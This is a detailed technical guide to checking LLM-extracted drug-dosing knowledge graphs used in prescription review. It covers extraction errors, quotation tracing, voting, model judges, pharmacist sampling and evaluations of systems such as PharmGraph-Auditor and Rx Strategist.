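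The software can use a wrong entry and still reach the right verdict. A limit that is too high causes a false approval only when an order falls between the true limit and the stored one. The expected harm from such an entry depends on how often the software uses it, how often an order falls in that gap, and how badly such a dose would hurt the patient. The two entries below are invented.

| | Antihistamine, maximum stored 20% too high | Methotrexate, weekly maximum stored as a daily one |
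|---|---|---|
| Lookups a day | 500 | 5 |
| Orders that fall in the gap | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| False approvals | 5 a day | About 4 a year |
| Likely effect on the patient | Drowsiness | Possible death |

The methotrexate entry is the one to fix first, even though the antihistamine entry would lead to several hundred times as many false approvals.

### Safeguards in the lookup

The first safeguard is to have ordinary software write the database query. In PharmGraph-Auditor, a language model lists the checks a prescription needs, and a rule-based program turns each one into a query. This prevents the model from inventing a database field or leaving out the drug's name. The model can still leave a check off the list, so the dose check should run automatically for every drug.

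Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, used the same approach. Their program fills in prewritten queries, leaves a term unmatched if it finds no reliable match, and instructs the language model to report insufficient evidence where the graph has no answer. Three clinical experts found unsupported statements in none of the full system's answers and in 11 of 78 answers from the same model without the graph.

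The full system averaged only 3.05 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.02 for the model alone, even though the researchers wrote the questions from the same publications they used to build the graph. An answer can match the graph and still be incomplete or wrong. Li and colleagues warn that errors in the graph, or a query that follows an irrelevant path, can affect the answer.

Fixed queries also limit how much the software retrieves. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary document search with systems that search automatically built graphs, using medical questions. One graph system found 84% of the evidence needed, against 72% for ordinary search, but its results were much less relevant (39% against 63%). Extra material is a nuisance in a general answer but dangerous in a dose check, because each additional dose is another value that a wrong order might match.

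The software should accept only a diagnosis that matches the full code exactly or a synonym that a pharmacist has already approved. If it finds neither, it should stop and show the pharmacist the possible diseases. A language model can suggest a match, as long as a person confirms it before the software uses the dose.

An automatic confidence check is a weaker substitute. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, point out that a search that ranks candidates always returns the top-ranked one, even when the right one is missing from the graph. Their system converts the candidates' scores into probabilities and divides 1 by the sum of their squares. Three candidates at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.2, which indicates a clear favourite, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 2.9. If the result is above a set threshold, the system stops following the graph and retrieves the original text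 instead.

This check has a serious gap when used on dosing graphs. If the graph lists only one disease for a drug, that disease gets a probability of 1 and the check returns 1, the best possible value, however poorly the disease fits the patient. The check can detect when candidate diseases have similar probabilities, but not when all of them are wrong. Many drugs have only one or two uses in children, so the gap would matter most for children's prescriptions.

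Once the software has the right entry, ordinary code should compare the prescription with it. The program multiplies the dose per kilogram by the child's weight, then tests the single dose, the daily total and the interval separately. A few lines of code would have flagged the 2,000 mg of paracetamol that GPT-4o-mini approved. The program should give no verdict if a field it needs is empty, such as the weight for a dose in mg/kg. A language model can then write the explanation, without being able to change the verdict.

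### Is it safe to fall back on the adult dose?

A drug often has dozens of dosing rules, and PharmGraph-Auditor selects one using what Zhu and colleagues call an evidence selection tree. It first searches for a rule that exactly fits the patient, for example a 65-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL a minute. If there is none, it uses the most specific broader rule that applies, such as one for any kidney impairment. If no broader rule applies, it uses the standard adult dose.

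Zhu and colleagues did not test this last step separately. The table below shows the method applied to losartan for high blood pressure, using a graph with some entries missing. The doses come from the Drugs.com monograph.

| Patient | Missing from the graph | What the tree selects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 45 with no other illness | Nothing relevant | Adult starting dose, 50 mg | Correct |
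| Adult with a history of liver impairment | The 25 mg starting dose for these patients | Adult starting dose, 50 mg | Twice the recommended dose passes |
| Child of eight with a creatinine clearance of 25 | The advice against using losartan | Ordinary children's dose, 0.7 mg/kg | A drug the child should not have passes |
| Child of five who weighs 18 kg | Any dose, because the monograph gives none under age six | Adult starting dose, 50 mg | 2.8 mg/kg passes, twice the maximum for older children |

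The fallback works for the first patient and fails for the other three. The failures for the second and third patients come from omissions during extraction, which affected 15% to 18% of the table records in Zhu and colleagues' test. The failure for the fourth can occur even if extraction is perfect, and the tree's written description makes no exception for children.

PharmGraph-Auditor's second safeguard is to report an information gap when the patient's record lacks something a rule requires. This can fail too, because the model that writes the report receives only the one rule the tree selected. For a patient with no kidney result, the tree might discard the kidney rule and select the standard adult dose, which has no kidney condition and so gives the model no basis for reporting a gap. The same happens if the kidney rule is missing from the graph, so one omission can make both safeguards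 fail.

Selecting a single rule is also risky for a patient with two conditions. If a drug has one reduced dose for kidney impairment and another for liver impairment, a patient with both may need a lower dose than either rule gives, or a different drug.

The software should therefore collect every patient characteristic that the drug's rules mention, and report any that the record lacks, before it discards any rules. It should never apply an adult rule to a child as a fallback. For an adult with a known kidney or liver problem, it should use the standard dose only if the graph records that no adjustment is needed. If the field reads "source gives no advice" or "not yet checked", it should send the order to a pharmacist. If more than one special rule applies, the pharmacist should decide.

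This would send more prescriptions to pharmacists who are already short of time. A hospital can limit the extra work by filling in the missing fields for its most-used drugs first. It should also display "no dose on file" differently from "dose too high", so that staff don't learn to dismiss both.

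## How to check the entries before use

A builder can check a generated entry by running a program on it, repeating the extraction, having a second language model review it, comparing it with a curated drug database, or having a pharmacist read it. A program takes almost no time per entry, while a pharmacist needs several minutes. The faster checks should come first so that pharmacists can concentrate on the errors those checks miss.

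### Rules that a program can test

A program can find some errors by looking at the entries alone. Five rules cover the basics:

- Every required field has a value, or a recorded reason for having none.
- The unit is on a list that a pharmacist has approved for that drug.
- The age bands for the same drug, disease and route have no gaps or overlaps.
- The lower limit is not above the upper limit, and the starting dose is not above the maximum.
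- The single dose times the number of doses a day is within the daily maximum.

The table below applies these rules to nine faulty entries. The faults are invented.

| Entry in the graph | Fault | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, age 8 to under 10: 5–10 mg once daily | No route | Required fields |
| Levothyroxine, up to 3 months: 10–15 mg/kg a day | Milligrams instead of micrograms | Approved units |
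| Rosuvastatin, one band for ages 10 to 17 and another from 18 | Upper limit stored as exactly 17, so a patient aged 17 and a half has no dose | Age bands |
| Losartan, children: start with 7 mg/kg a day, maximum 1.4 mg/kg | Misplaced decimal point in the starting dose | Starting dose and maximum |
| Losartan, adults: 100 mg twice a day, maximum 100 mg a day | Daily total stored as a single dose | Daily maximum |
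| Losartan, children: start with 0.7 mg/kg a day, maximum 14 mg/kg | Misplaced decimal point in the maximum | None |
| Losartan, children: start with 1.4 mg/kg a day, maximum 1.4 mg/kg | Maximum copied into the starting dose | None |
| Losartan, adults: start with 50 mg | Lower dose for patients short of body fluid left out | None |
| Losartan, adults with a history of liver impairment: no entry | Omission | None |

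The rules catch the first five faults because each leaves something incomplete or contradictory. They miss the next three because those entries look complete and consistent, and they miss the absent liver entry because there is nothing to test.

The program can also multiply a child's mg/kg dose by a typical weight for the child's age and compare the result with the adult maximum. This rule would catch the entry with a maximum of 14 mg/kg a day. That entry allows 280 mg a day for a 20 kg child, although the usual adult range for high blood pressure ends at 100 mg. Some correct entries may also break the rule, so the program should send any entry that breaks it to a pharmacist instead of deleting it.

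The rule that every age band must have a dose needs an exception for bands where the source gives none. The losartan monograph, for example, gives no dose for children under six, and a builder who insisted on filling that band might rerun the model until it invented one. The program should accept a band marked "source gives no dose".

Entries that follow the rules can still be inaccurate. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) had a model fill in facts about plants, fish and pets using fixed lists of fields and values. Of 10.8 million fields, the model left 37% blank. A program rejected only 0.09% because they did not match the lists, but 9.46% because the model's supporting quotation was not in the source text. The prompt named the fields and summarised the allowed values, which probably explains why so few failed the list check.

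A builder should also keep a set of faulty entries like the one above and run the rules on them after every change to the program, because a rule with a programming mistake may pass every entry.

### Tracing each dose to its source

The next check compares each entry with the reference text it came from. The model copies the exact words that support the dose, and a program searches the text for them.

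Asking the model for line numbers is less reliable. In an experiment in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), roughly half of the provenance that models supplied was unverifiable. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a paper on summarising several documents, points out that models miscount positions in a text. In its method, the model supplies only a quotation, and a program then locates it.

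If that program finds no exact match, it accepts a passage that is similar enough. This is too lenient for doses, because "start with 0.7 mg/kg" and "start with 7 mg/kg" differ by only two characters. A dosing program can ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, but it should require everything else to match.

The supporting passages that models supply often don't match the source text. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a project that used a model to extract data from chemistry articles. Of the 653 supporting passages the model supplied, only 325 largely matched the article's wording, and 115 had no verbatim overlap with it.

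The program should then check that the quotation contains the number and unit in the entry. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures* reports that a model extracted a daily dose of 25 mg from "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day", apparently by halving a dose that was already for half a tablet. This check would catch the error because the number 25 does not appear in the instruction.

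The checking program has to compare each number in full. A plain text search for "7 mg/kg" finds a match inside "0.7 mg/kg", so it would miss a misplaced decimal point. The program should also search the original document, not the cleaned text. If cleaning has turned "1,500 mcg" into "1,0.5 mg", a quotation containing that error will still match the cleaned text.

Some correct entries fail the number test because the graph stores a converted figure, such as 0.025 mg for 25 micrograms. To avoid this, the model should record the number and unit as printed, and ordinary code should do the conversion.

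A number can appear in the source and still be entered in the wrong field. In the chemistry project, 216 of the 235 extracted numbers appeared word for word in the article, and another 15 appeared there but belonged in a different field. A test that only checked whether the number appeared in the article would have passed those 15, or 6% of the total.

An entry can also pass every test and still be wrong because the model left out a condition. Suppose a reference text reads "Adults: start with 50 mg once daily. Use 25 mg if the patient may be short of body fluid." The model writes an entry for all adults and quotes only the first sentence.

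| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The quotation is in the reference text | Pass |
| The quotation contains the number 50 and the unit mg | Pass |
| The quotation gives the interval, once daily | Pass |
| The entry breaks none of the automatic rules | Pass |
| The entry is right for a dehydrated adult | No, the dose is twice what it should be |

Zhu and colleagues required a source quotation for every fact in PharmGraph-Auditor, but up to about a fifth of its table records were wrong.

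The check is stronger if the program also searches the sentences around the quotation for words such as "if", "unless", "not", "below" and "impairment", and sends the entry to a pharmacist when no field accounts for them. In the example, the "if" in the second sentence would trigger a review.

The program can also look for missing entries. It lists every dose in the reference text by position and marks those that an entry quotes. Any unmarked dose may be an omission. For losartan, the 25 mg under "Special Populations" would be unmarked if the model had never processed that section. This check needs only the reference text to find a missing entry, but it misses advice that contains no dose, such as "not recommended in severe kidney impairment".

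The program that checks quotations against the source should run again on the finished graph. Wang's pipeline was supposed to store only values whose quotations matched the source, but an audit of 5.4 million stored rows found exact matches for only 90%.

### Repeating the extraction

A builder can also repeat the extraction and keep what most runs agree on, as Sengupta and colleagues did for Medaka with five runs. This majority vote works well against random errors. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing the same wrong dose, at least three of the five would produce it only 0.9% of the time.

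But the runs are not independent, because they use the same model, prompt and text and differ only in the random choices the model makes as it writes. If a table loses its columns during conversion, the model may misread it in the same way every time. Suppose it misreads the same 5% of entries in every run and makes random errors in another 5%. The vote removes almost all of the random errors, but about 5% of the entries are still wrong, and all five runs agree on most of them.

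Running the model more times and taking a majority vote can make errors more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only reinforce it. If a model writes a particular wrong dose 60% of the time, that dose wins a majority vote 68% of the time with five runs and 85% of the time with 25.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same question agree but are wrong, using 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. Kousar and colleagues also found that models could be consistently wrong about paracetamol and ibuprofen doses.

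Most of this agreement seems to come from a model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated that tendency from some runs and simulated how often independent answers with the same tendency would agree. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement seen when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on the science questions and less on open-ended mathematics. Additional runs therefore mostly make it clearer which answer the model tends to give.

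Models that reason before answering make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the model. On a ten-option test, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 59% to 77%, and it rose in all ten comparisons. Giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident about did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

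All of these studies used exam questions. Copying a dose from a text is easier, so extractions that every run agrees on should be wrong far less often than 48% of the time. But the remaining errors are likely to be shared by every run.

Voting can also delete correct information. If a model extracts a kidney limit in 40% of its runs, the limit passes a majority vote of five runs only 32% of the time. A builder should keep every condition that any run finds and review any disagreement between runs. In Wang, 2,064 facts appeared in more than one version of the extraction, and the values differed for 26.5% of them. A list of such disagreements is a good place for a pharmacist to start.

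The program should compare the runs field by field. If it compares whole phrases, it will count "50 mg daily" and "50 mg once a day" as votes for different answers, although they mean the same thing.

### Second models as judges and critics

A second model is a better check than another run of the first, but the two models still share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them. A model acting as a judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it shared the mistake.

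Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what a larger panel is worth. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This resembles checking an entry against its quotation. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

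*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so a panel would probably do better on plain dosing statements.

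Sengupta and colleagues had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the same 3,549 facts that people had checked by hand.

| | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,427 | 3,439 |
| Incomplete | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong | 34 | 24 |

They describe this as strong agreement and suggest using model judges for large-scale checks. But they compare only the totals. Anywhere from none to all of the 24 facts the judge marked wrong could be among the 34 that people found, so the judge caught at most 71% of those 34.

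The judge accepted drowsiness as a side effect of one medicine because "somnolence is a common side effect". That makes the side effect plausible but doesn't show that the leaflet mentions it. If the judge reasoned this way about doses, it would accept 50 mg of losartan for a dehydrated patient, since 50 mg is a common starting dose. The prompt should require the judge to quote the words in the reference text that support each field, and a program should check those quotes as before.

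Some methods have a model check entries without seeing the source. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model score each fact in a graph for reliability and deleted those with low scores. In a dosing graph, this would again mean relying on the model's memory to decide which doses are correct. It might also delete unusual but correct entries, such as a low dose for a rare kidney problem, and the software might then fall back on the standard dose.

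Their method also merges nodes with similar meanings. By default, this removed 40% of the nodes, and answers to questions about farming, computing and law usually improved, according to a model that compared them. Doses depend on finer distinctions, such as the one between heterozygous and homozygous familial hypercholesterolemia. Their names are very similar, and merging them could allow a 20 mg dose of rosuvastatin for a nine-year-old with the heterozygous form, who should have at most 10 mg.

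A critic can correct or reject a fact as well as score it. In the system that Ryzhenko and colleagues built, the critic checks that each link is of an allowed type, rereads the sentence for a missed negation, and rejects vague terms such as "symptoms". It then accepts, rewrites or rejects the fact. Their small test gave only weak evidence that this raises accuracy, but the checks are sensible. Any entry the critic rewrites should go through the automatic rules and the quotation test again.

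The system quarantines doubtful facts in a separate store until a person reviews them. It still checks quarantined contraindications when it looks up a drug, and lowers the drug's score if it finds any. A dosing graph can work similarly. If a quarantined entry would restrict a dose, the order can go to a pharmacist, but a quarantined entry that would permit a dose should have no effect until somebody approves it.

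### Why a model should not repair the graph alone

When a rule finds a contradiction, a builder may want a language model to fix it. Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri tested this in *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025), using six small open models and artificial patient records. They created 165 cases in which a patient was taking a drug containing an ingredient they were allergic to. In each case, either the ingredient entry or the allergy entry was false, and the right repair was to delete the false one.

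Many repairs removed the contradiction without correcting the error. With one style of prompt, Gemma 2 always removed the contradiction but never chose the right repair. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result of any model, with 38% of its repairs right. Phi-4 often deleted the record that the patient was taking the drug, which satisfies the rule but hides the danger.

If an entry has a starting dose of 7 mg/kg and a maximum of 1.4 mg/kg, a model could correct the starting dose to 0.7 mg/kg, or it could raise the maximum to 14 mg/kg. Either change satisfies the rule that the starting dose can't exceed the maximum, but the second allows doses up to ten times the correct maximum and removes the only sign that something was wrong.

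The models in this test had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and current ones would probably choose better. The tested models also had no reference text. A model given the reference text can propose a repair, but a pharmacist should approve it, and the graph should keep the old value.

### Comparing with a curated drug database

A curated database is a more independent check, because the people who compiled it are unlikely to have made the same copying mistakes as the model. The builder needs a licence that allows the comparison. A program then matches each entry with the database's dose for the same drug, disease, patient group and route, and converts both doses to the same unit.

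The ratio between the two doses often suggests what went wrong.

| Larger dose divided by smaller dose | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Micrograms and milligrams confused | The unit in the quotation |
| 10 | Misplaced decimal point | The number in the quotation |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Daily total confused with a single dose | The interval |
| Close to 1 | Rounding, or different guidelines | The edition of each source |
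| One source has no dose | Omission, or an off-label use | The whole reference text |

The ratio can suggest an error but can't confirm one. Liem and colleagues found respected references whose meropenem doses for newborns differed by a factor of three. A program could wrongly flag that difference as a mix-up between daily and single doses.

When the dose in an entry differs from the dose in another reference, a pharmacist should first reopen the text that the entry cites. If the model copied the dose wrongly, the pharmacist corrects the entry and looks for the same mistake in other entries from that table or page. If the entry matches the cited text and the references disagree, the pharmacist should follow the hospital's written rule for such conflicts to choose which dose the software uses. Averaging the two would produce a dose that neither source recommends.

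Automatically replacing the entry with the database's dose is also a mistake, because curated rules have errors and gaps too. At the hospital that Zhu and colleagues studied, staff had maintained the checking rules by hand for more than 20 years, and 48% of the alerts those rules raised in the study were false.

Agreement between an entry and a dosing database is good evidence that the model copied the dose correctly, but weaker evidence that the dose is right, since both may rely on the same label or handbook. The comparison is also least helpful for the doses that most need checking, because databases have fewer doses for newborns and rare uses. References also disagree so often about children's antibiotics that a pharmacist will have many real differences to settle.

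### What a random sample can prove

After these checks, a pharmacist can estimate how many errors remain by comparing a random sample of entries with the reference texts. If a share *p* of entries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random entries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a pharmacist checks a sample of 300 entries and finds no errors, that rules out an error rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In a graph of 10,000 entries, up to 100 could still be wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. By that rule, ruling out an error rate above 0.1%, or ten wrong entries in 10,000, would take an error-free sample of about 3,000. The exact number is closer to 2,600 because a sample that large covers a good part of the graph.

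The limit rises quickly if the pharmacist finds any errors.

| Errors found in 300 entries | Error rate in the sample | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong entries in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Up to 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Up to 160 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Up to 260 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | Up to 560 |

Even a perfect audit score can leave many unsupported values undetected. In Wang's audit, all 100 sampled quotations supported their values, from which Wang calculates that at least 96.3% of such values have a supporting quotation. (Wang's formula is slightly stricter than the one above.) The sample came from about 5.1 million rows, so nearly 190,000 of them could still lack support.

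These limits also depend on the pharmacist noticing every error. If the pharmacist misses one error in five, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out only error rates above 1.25%. Sampling entries can't reveal missing ones, so the pharmacist also has to read some whole monographs and look for doses and limits that the graph lacks.

A low overall error rate can also hide a dangerously high rate in one group of entries. If 500 of the 10,000 entries are for newborns, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are right, up to 18% of the newborn entries could be wrong. A builder who wants an error rate for newborns has to draw a separate sample of those entries.

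### Which entries need two pharmacists

For some groups even a 1% error rate is too high, and two pharmacists should check every entry:

- **Children.** Their doses depend on age and weight, the references often disagree, and a small slip can be a large overdose.
- **Drugs with a narrow safety margin.** For these drugs, such as methotrexate, the harmful dose is close to the effective one.
- **Patients with poor kidney function.** The limits are often in a different part of the text from the main dose, so a model can easily miss them.

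Both pharmacists need the reference text open. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a senior pharmacist who reviewed real prescriptions from memory raised no false alarms but found only 17 of the 37 problems.

The second review should also be independent of the first. One pharmacist can compare the entry with the text, while the other reads the text without seeing the entry and writes down the dose and all its conditions. A program then compares what the second pharmacist wrote with the entry. This takes more effort than approving a finished entry, but it is much better at finding dropped conditions because the entry can't influence the second pharmacist. If each pharmacist missed 20% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would miss 4%. In practice they would miss somewhat more, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead both.

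### A plan for 10,000 entries

The plan below assumes that 2,500 of the 10,000 entries are in the three high-risk groups and that a pharmacist needs six minutes to review an entry, or five if a program has already flagged the problem. All the figures are invented, so a hospital should replace them with its own.

| Step | Entries | Pharmacist time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the automatic rules and quotation tests | 10,000 | None |
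| Have two pharmacists review every high-risk entry | 2,500 | 500 hours |
| Fix other entries that failed a program's test | 700 | 58 hours |
| Settle other differences from the curated database | 800 | 67 hours |
| Review a random sample of the remaining 6,000 | 300 | 30 hours |
| Read 100 whole monographs for missing entries, at 30 minutes each | – | 50 hours |
| Total | | 705 hours |

Checking the entries this way would take one full-time pharmacist about 18 weeks. Having two pharmacists review all 10,000 entries would take 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of full-time work.

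The sample may well contain errors. If 5% of the remaining 6,000 entries were wrong, the pharmacist would find about 15 errors in a sample of 300. Correcting those 15 would leave about 285 errors in the graph. The builder should find out what caused the errors, fix every entry with the same cause, and draw a new sample. If the new sample also contains errors, one pharmacist should review all 6,000 entries, which brings the total to roughly 1,300 hours.

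Even if the sample contains no errors, up to 60 of the 6,000 entries could be wrong. A hospital that cannot accept that number has to pay for more review or put fewer drugs in the graph.

The hospital should be able to put the graph into use in stages, starting with the drugs it prescribes most. Until an entry has passed its checks, the software should treat it as missing and send the order to a pharmacist. A review queue alone does not protect anyone, because entries can be released before they are reviewed. Wang's database flagged facts about toxicity and physical hazards for priority review, but published them with a disclaimer before anyone had reviewed any of them.

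## How to test the whole system on prescriptions

Even when every entry in the graph is accurate, the software can retrieve the wrong entry or misapply the right one. A builder therefore has to run the complete system on prescriptions and compare its verdicts with those of pharmacists. Rx Strategist and PharmGraph-Auditor both report this kind of test, but neither shows how often the system misses a wrong dose.

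### Rx Strategist's 20 prescriptions

Phan and colleagues tested their system on 20 real prescriptions from Vietnamese hospitals, mostly for adults. A panel of three hospital pharmacists, each with more than five years' experience, decided whether each drug was appropriate, and their verdicts served as the answer key. Pharmacists with one, three and five years' experience judged the same prescriptions, as did several language models.

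The paper gives only percentages, so the counts below are reconstructed from them. Rx Strategist's 75.93% accuracy, 82.67% precision and 82.67% recall fit a test of 108 drugs, of which 75 were appropriate and 33 were not. The same totals fit eight of the paper's ten sets of results. The other two fit if the models left some drugs unjudged, which Phan and colleagues say one of those models tended to do.

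| Reviewer | Inappropriate drugs passed (of 33) | Appropriate drugs flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Rx Strategist | 13 | 13 |
| Pharmacist, five years' experience | 15 | 11 |
| Pharmacist, three years' experience | 16 | 14 |
| Pharmacist, one year's experience | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 25 | 7 |

Rx Strategist approved 39% of the inappropriate drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 56%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval treats the 108 drugs as independent when they came from only 20 prescriptions. Phan and colleagues conclude that the system performs at the level of a pharmacist with five years' experience. The system and the pharmacist differed by only two false approvals, which is too few to tell which is more accurate, and both approved more than a third of the inappropriate drugs.

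The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is more informative, because Rx Strategist runs on that model. The full system cut false approvals from 25 to 13 but raised false alarms from 7 to 13. Most of this change is not visible in the accuracy, which rose from 70% to 76%. A program that approved all 108 drugs would have scored 69%.

### Why that test cannot validate the dosing graph

Each drug got a single verdict that covered both its indication and its dose. If the pharmacists judged a drug wrong for the disease, they did not assess its dose. Phan and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 inappropriate drugs had a wrong dose. If ten did, a system would have 13 false approvals whether it missed all ten and three wrong indications, or caught every wrong dose and missed 13 wrong indications.

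There was also no run without the dosing graph, so the improvement over GPT-4o-mini could have come entirely from comparing diagnosis codes. Phan and colleagues added a graph of drug interactions to two small Llama models, which raised accuracy by 8.33 percentage points, or nine drugs out of 108, but that graph was not for checking doses.

Rx Strategist flags any dose that differs from the starting dose, which makes errors in its dosing graph harder to see. If the graph wrongly gave losartan's starting dose as 100 mg, the software would still flag an order for 500 mg. It would approve a wrong order only if the order matched the wrong entry. A hospital would have to accept a range of doses to avoid constant false alarms, and errors in the limits of that range would then let more overdoses through than this test suggests.

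The test also covered little of the graph. Even if all 108 drugs were different, they would cover only 6% of the 1,780 active ingredients. The patients were mostly adults, so the test barely checked the children's entries for 923 ingredients.

### PharmGraph-Auditor's 500 audit points

Zhu and colleagues applied all five of the pharmacist's checks to 100 real inpatient records, which gave 500 audit points, 37 of which had a problem. They compared their system with the hospital's rule-based software and with a senior pharmacist working from memory. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

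| Reviewer | Problems found (of 37) | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Hospital's rule system | 25 | 12 | 23 |
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 20 | 0 |

PharmGraph-Auditor's recall was 70.3% and its precision 74.3%. Because the test included so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 54% to 83%. The system found only one more problem than the old rules, so its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms.

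Most of those false alarms seem to have been about indications. The indication check had a precision of 0.46, which fits 6 correct flags out of 13 and would account for seven of the nine false alarms. For example, the system flagged saline used to dissolve drugs or flush a line, because package inserts do not list those uses as indications. Zhu and colleagues report perfect or near-perfect precision on doses.

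PharmGraph-Auditor found most of the problems in special populations, such as frail elderly people, while the old rules found none. So on the other four checks, including dose, the old rules found at least as many problems as PharmGraph-Auditor. A hospital that switched off its old rules might therefore miss problems it now catches.

The study's main weakness is its answer key. A pharmacist first reviewed the prescriptions from memory, then reviewed them again using what PharmGraph-Auditor's own database retrieved. The 37 problems in the key are the ones found in that second review.

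Suppose the database lacks losartan's lower starting dose for adults with a history of liver impairment. The pharmacist then accepts the standard 50 mg, the key lists no problem, and the system is marked correct for approving a dose that is too high. Missing entries are among the most important errors to find when testing a generated database, and a key made this way tends to hide them. If the key had left out eight problems that the system also missed, the true recall would be 26 out of 45, or 58%.

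The answer key also affects the pharmacist's figures. Zhu and colleagues credit the retrieved information for the rise from 17 problems to 37, but the pharmacist was also seeing the prescriptions for the second time. The pharmacist had perfect precision when working from memory, but this means only that the pharmacist did not later withdraw any of the 17.

### Made-up prescriptions are easier

PharmGraph-Auditor did much better on artificial cases. Zhu and colleagues gave package inserts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it write more than 1,000 prescriptions that broke the inserts' rules. Pharmacists checked a random sample of the cases. The researchers also ran two reduced versions of the system.

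| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79% | 95% |
| Whole package insert in the prompt, without the step-by-step checks | 58% | 76% |
| No stored knowledge and no step-by-step checks | 39% | 52% |

The full system missed 5% of the problems in these artificial cases, compared with 30% in the real records. Every artificial error contradicted a sentence in a package insert, the kind of document used to build such a database. Problems in real records can depend on a laboratory result, a clinical note or a hospital routine that no insert mentions. A builder should therefore not use a score on artificial cases to predict how many errors the system will miss in a hospital.

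In the reduced versions, adding the package insert raised recall from 52% to 76%, which shows that reference information helps. The further rise to 95% came from the database and the step-by-step checks together, so the test does not separate their effects. The test also did not include a version with an expert-corrected database, which would have shown how many problems the system missed because of extraction errors.

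### Does a graph beat the alternatives?

Ryzhenko and colleagues compared a graph with ordinary document search on 30 questions about drug safety. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 1 against an expert's recommendation. The average score over three runs was 0.545 with the graph and 0.443 with document search (p = 0.04). The answer was better with the graph on 20 questions and with document search on the other 10.

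The largest gains came on questions about contraindications and numerical limits, which is encouraging for dosing. But the graph version also received a list of normal ranges for laboratory results, which may explain part of its advantage on numerical questions. The whole graph had only 39 nodes and 37 relationships, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would search thousands of dosing entries. When the program failed to recognise a drug's name, it retrieved nothing from the graph, while document search still found related text. Both averages are low for a safety check, and none of the questions came from real patient records.

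A builder should also test how well a language model does without a graph. Abu-Farha and colleagues wrote 60 paediatric cases that can be used for this comparison. The cases contain 30 errors, made up of 12 wrong doses, 8 wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs, and a chatbot got credit only if it identified the actual error. These are the results in English.

| Chatbot | Errors found (of 30) | False alarms (on 30 correct cases) |
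|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 |

The paper's text gives 29 errors found for Gemini, but its percentages and its results by specialty add up to 27.

All four chatbots missed a smaller share of errors than Rx Strategist did, but this doesn't show that a hospital would do better without a graph. The test cases were tidy and complete, each had at most one error, and half were wrong. Most real orders are correct, so false alarms are a much bigger problem. If 50 of 1,000 orders were wrong and Copilot performed as it did here, it would find about 48 of them but also flag about 222 of the 950 correct ones, so only 18% of its alerts would be correct.

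Harder cases gave worse results. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, 94 of them in usage or dose. The share of problems detected ranged from 45% for ChatGPT (using the small GPT-4o-mini model) to 70% for Kimi. In paediatrics, the five chatbots detected 51% of problems on average.

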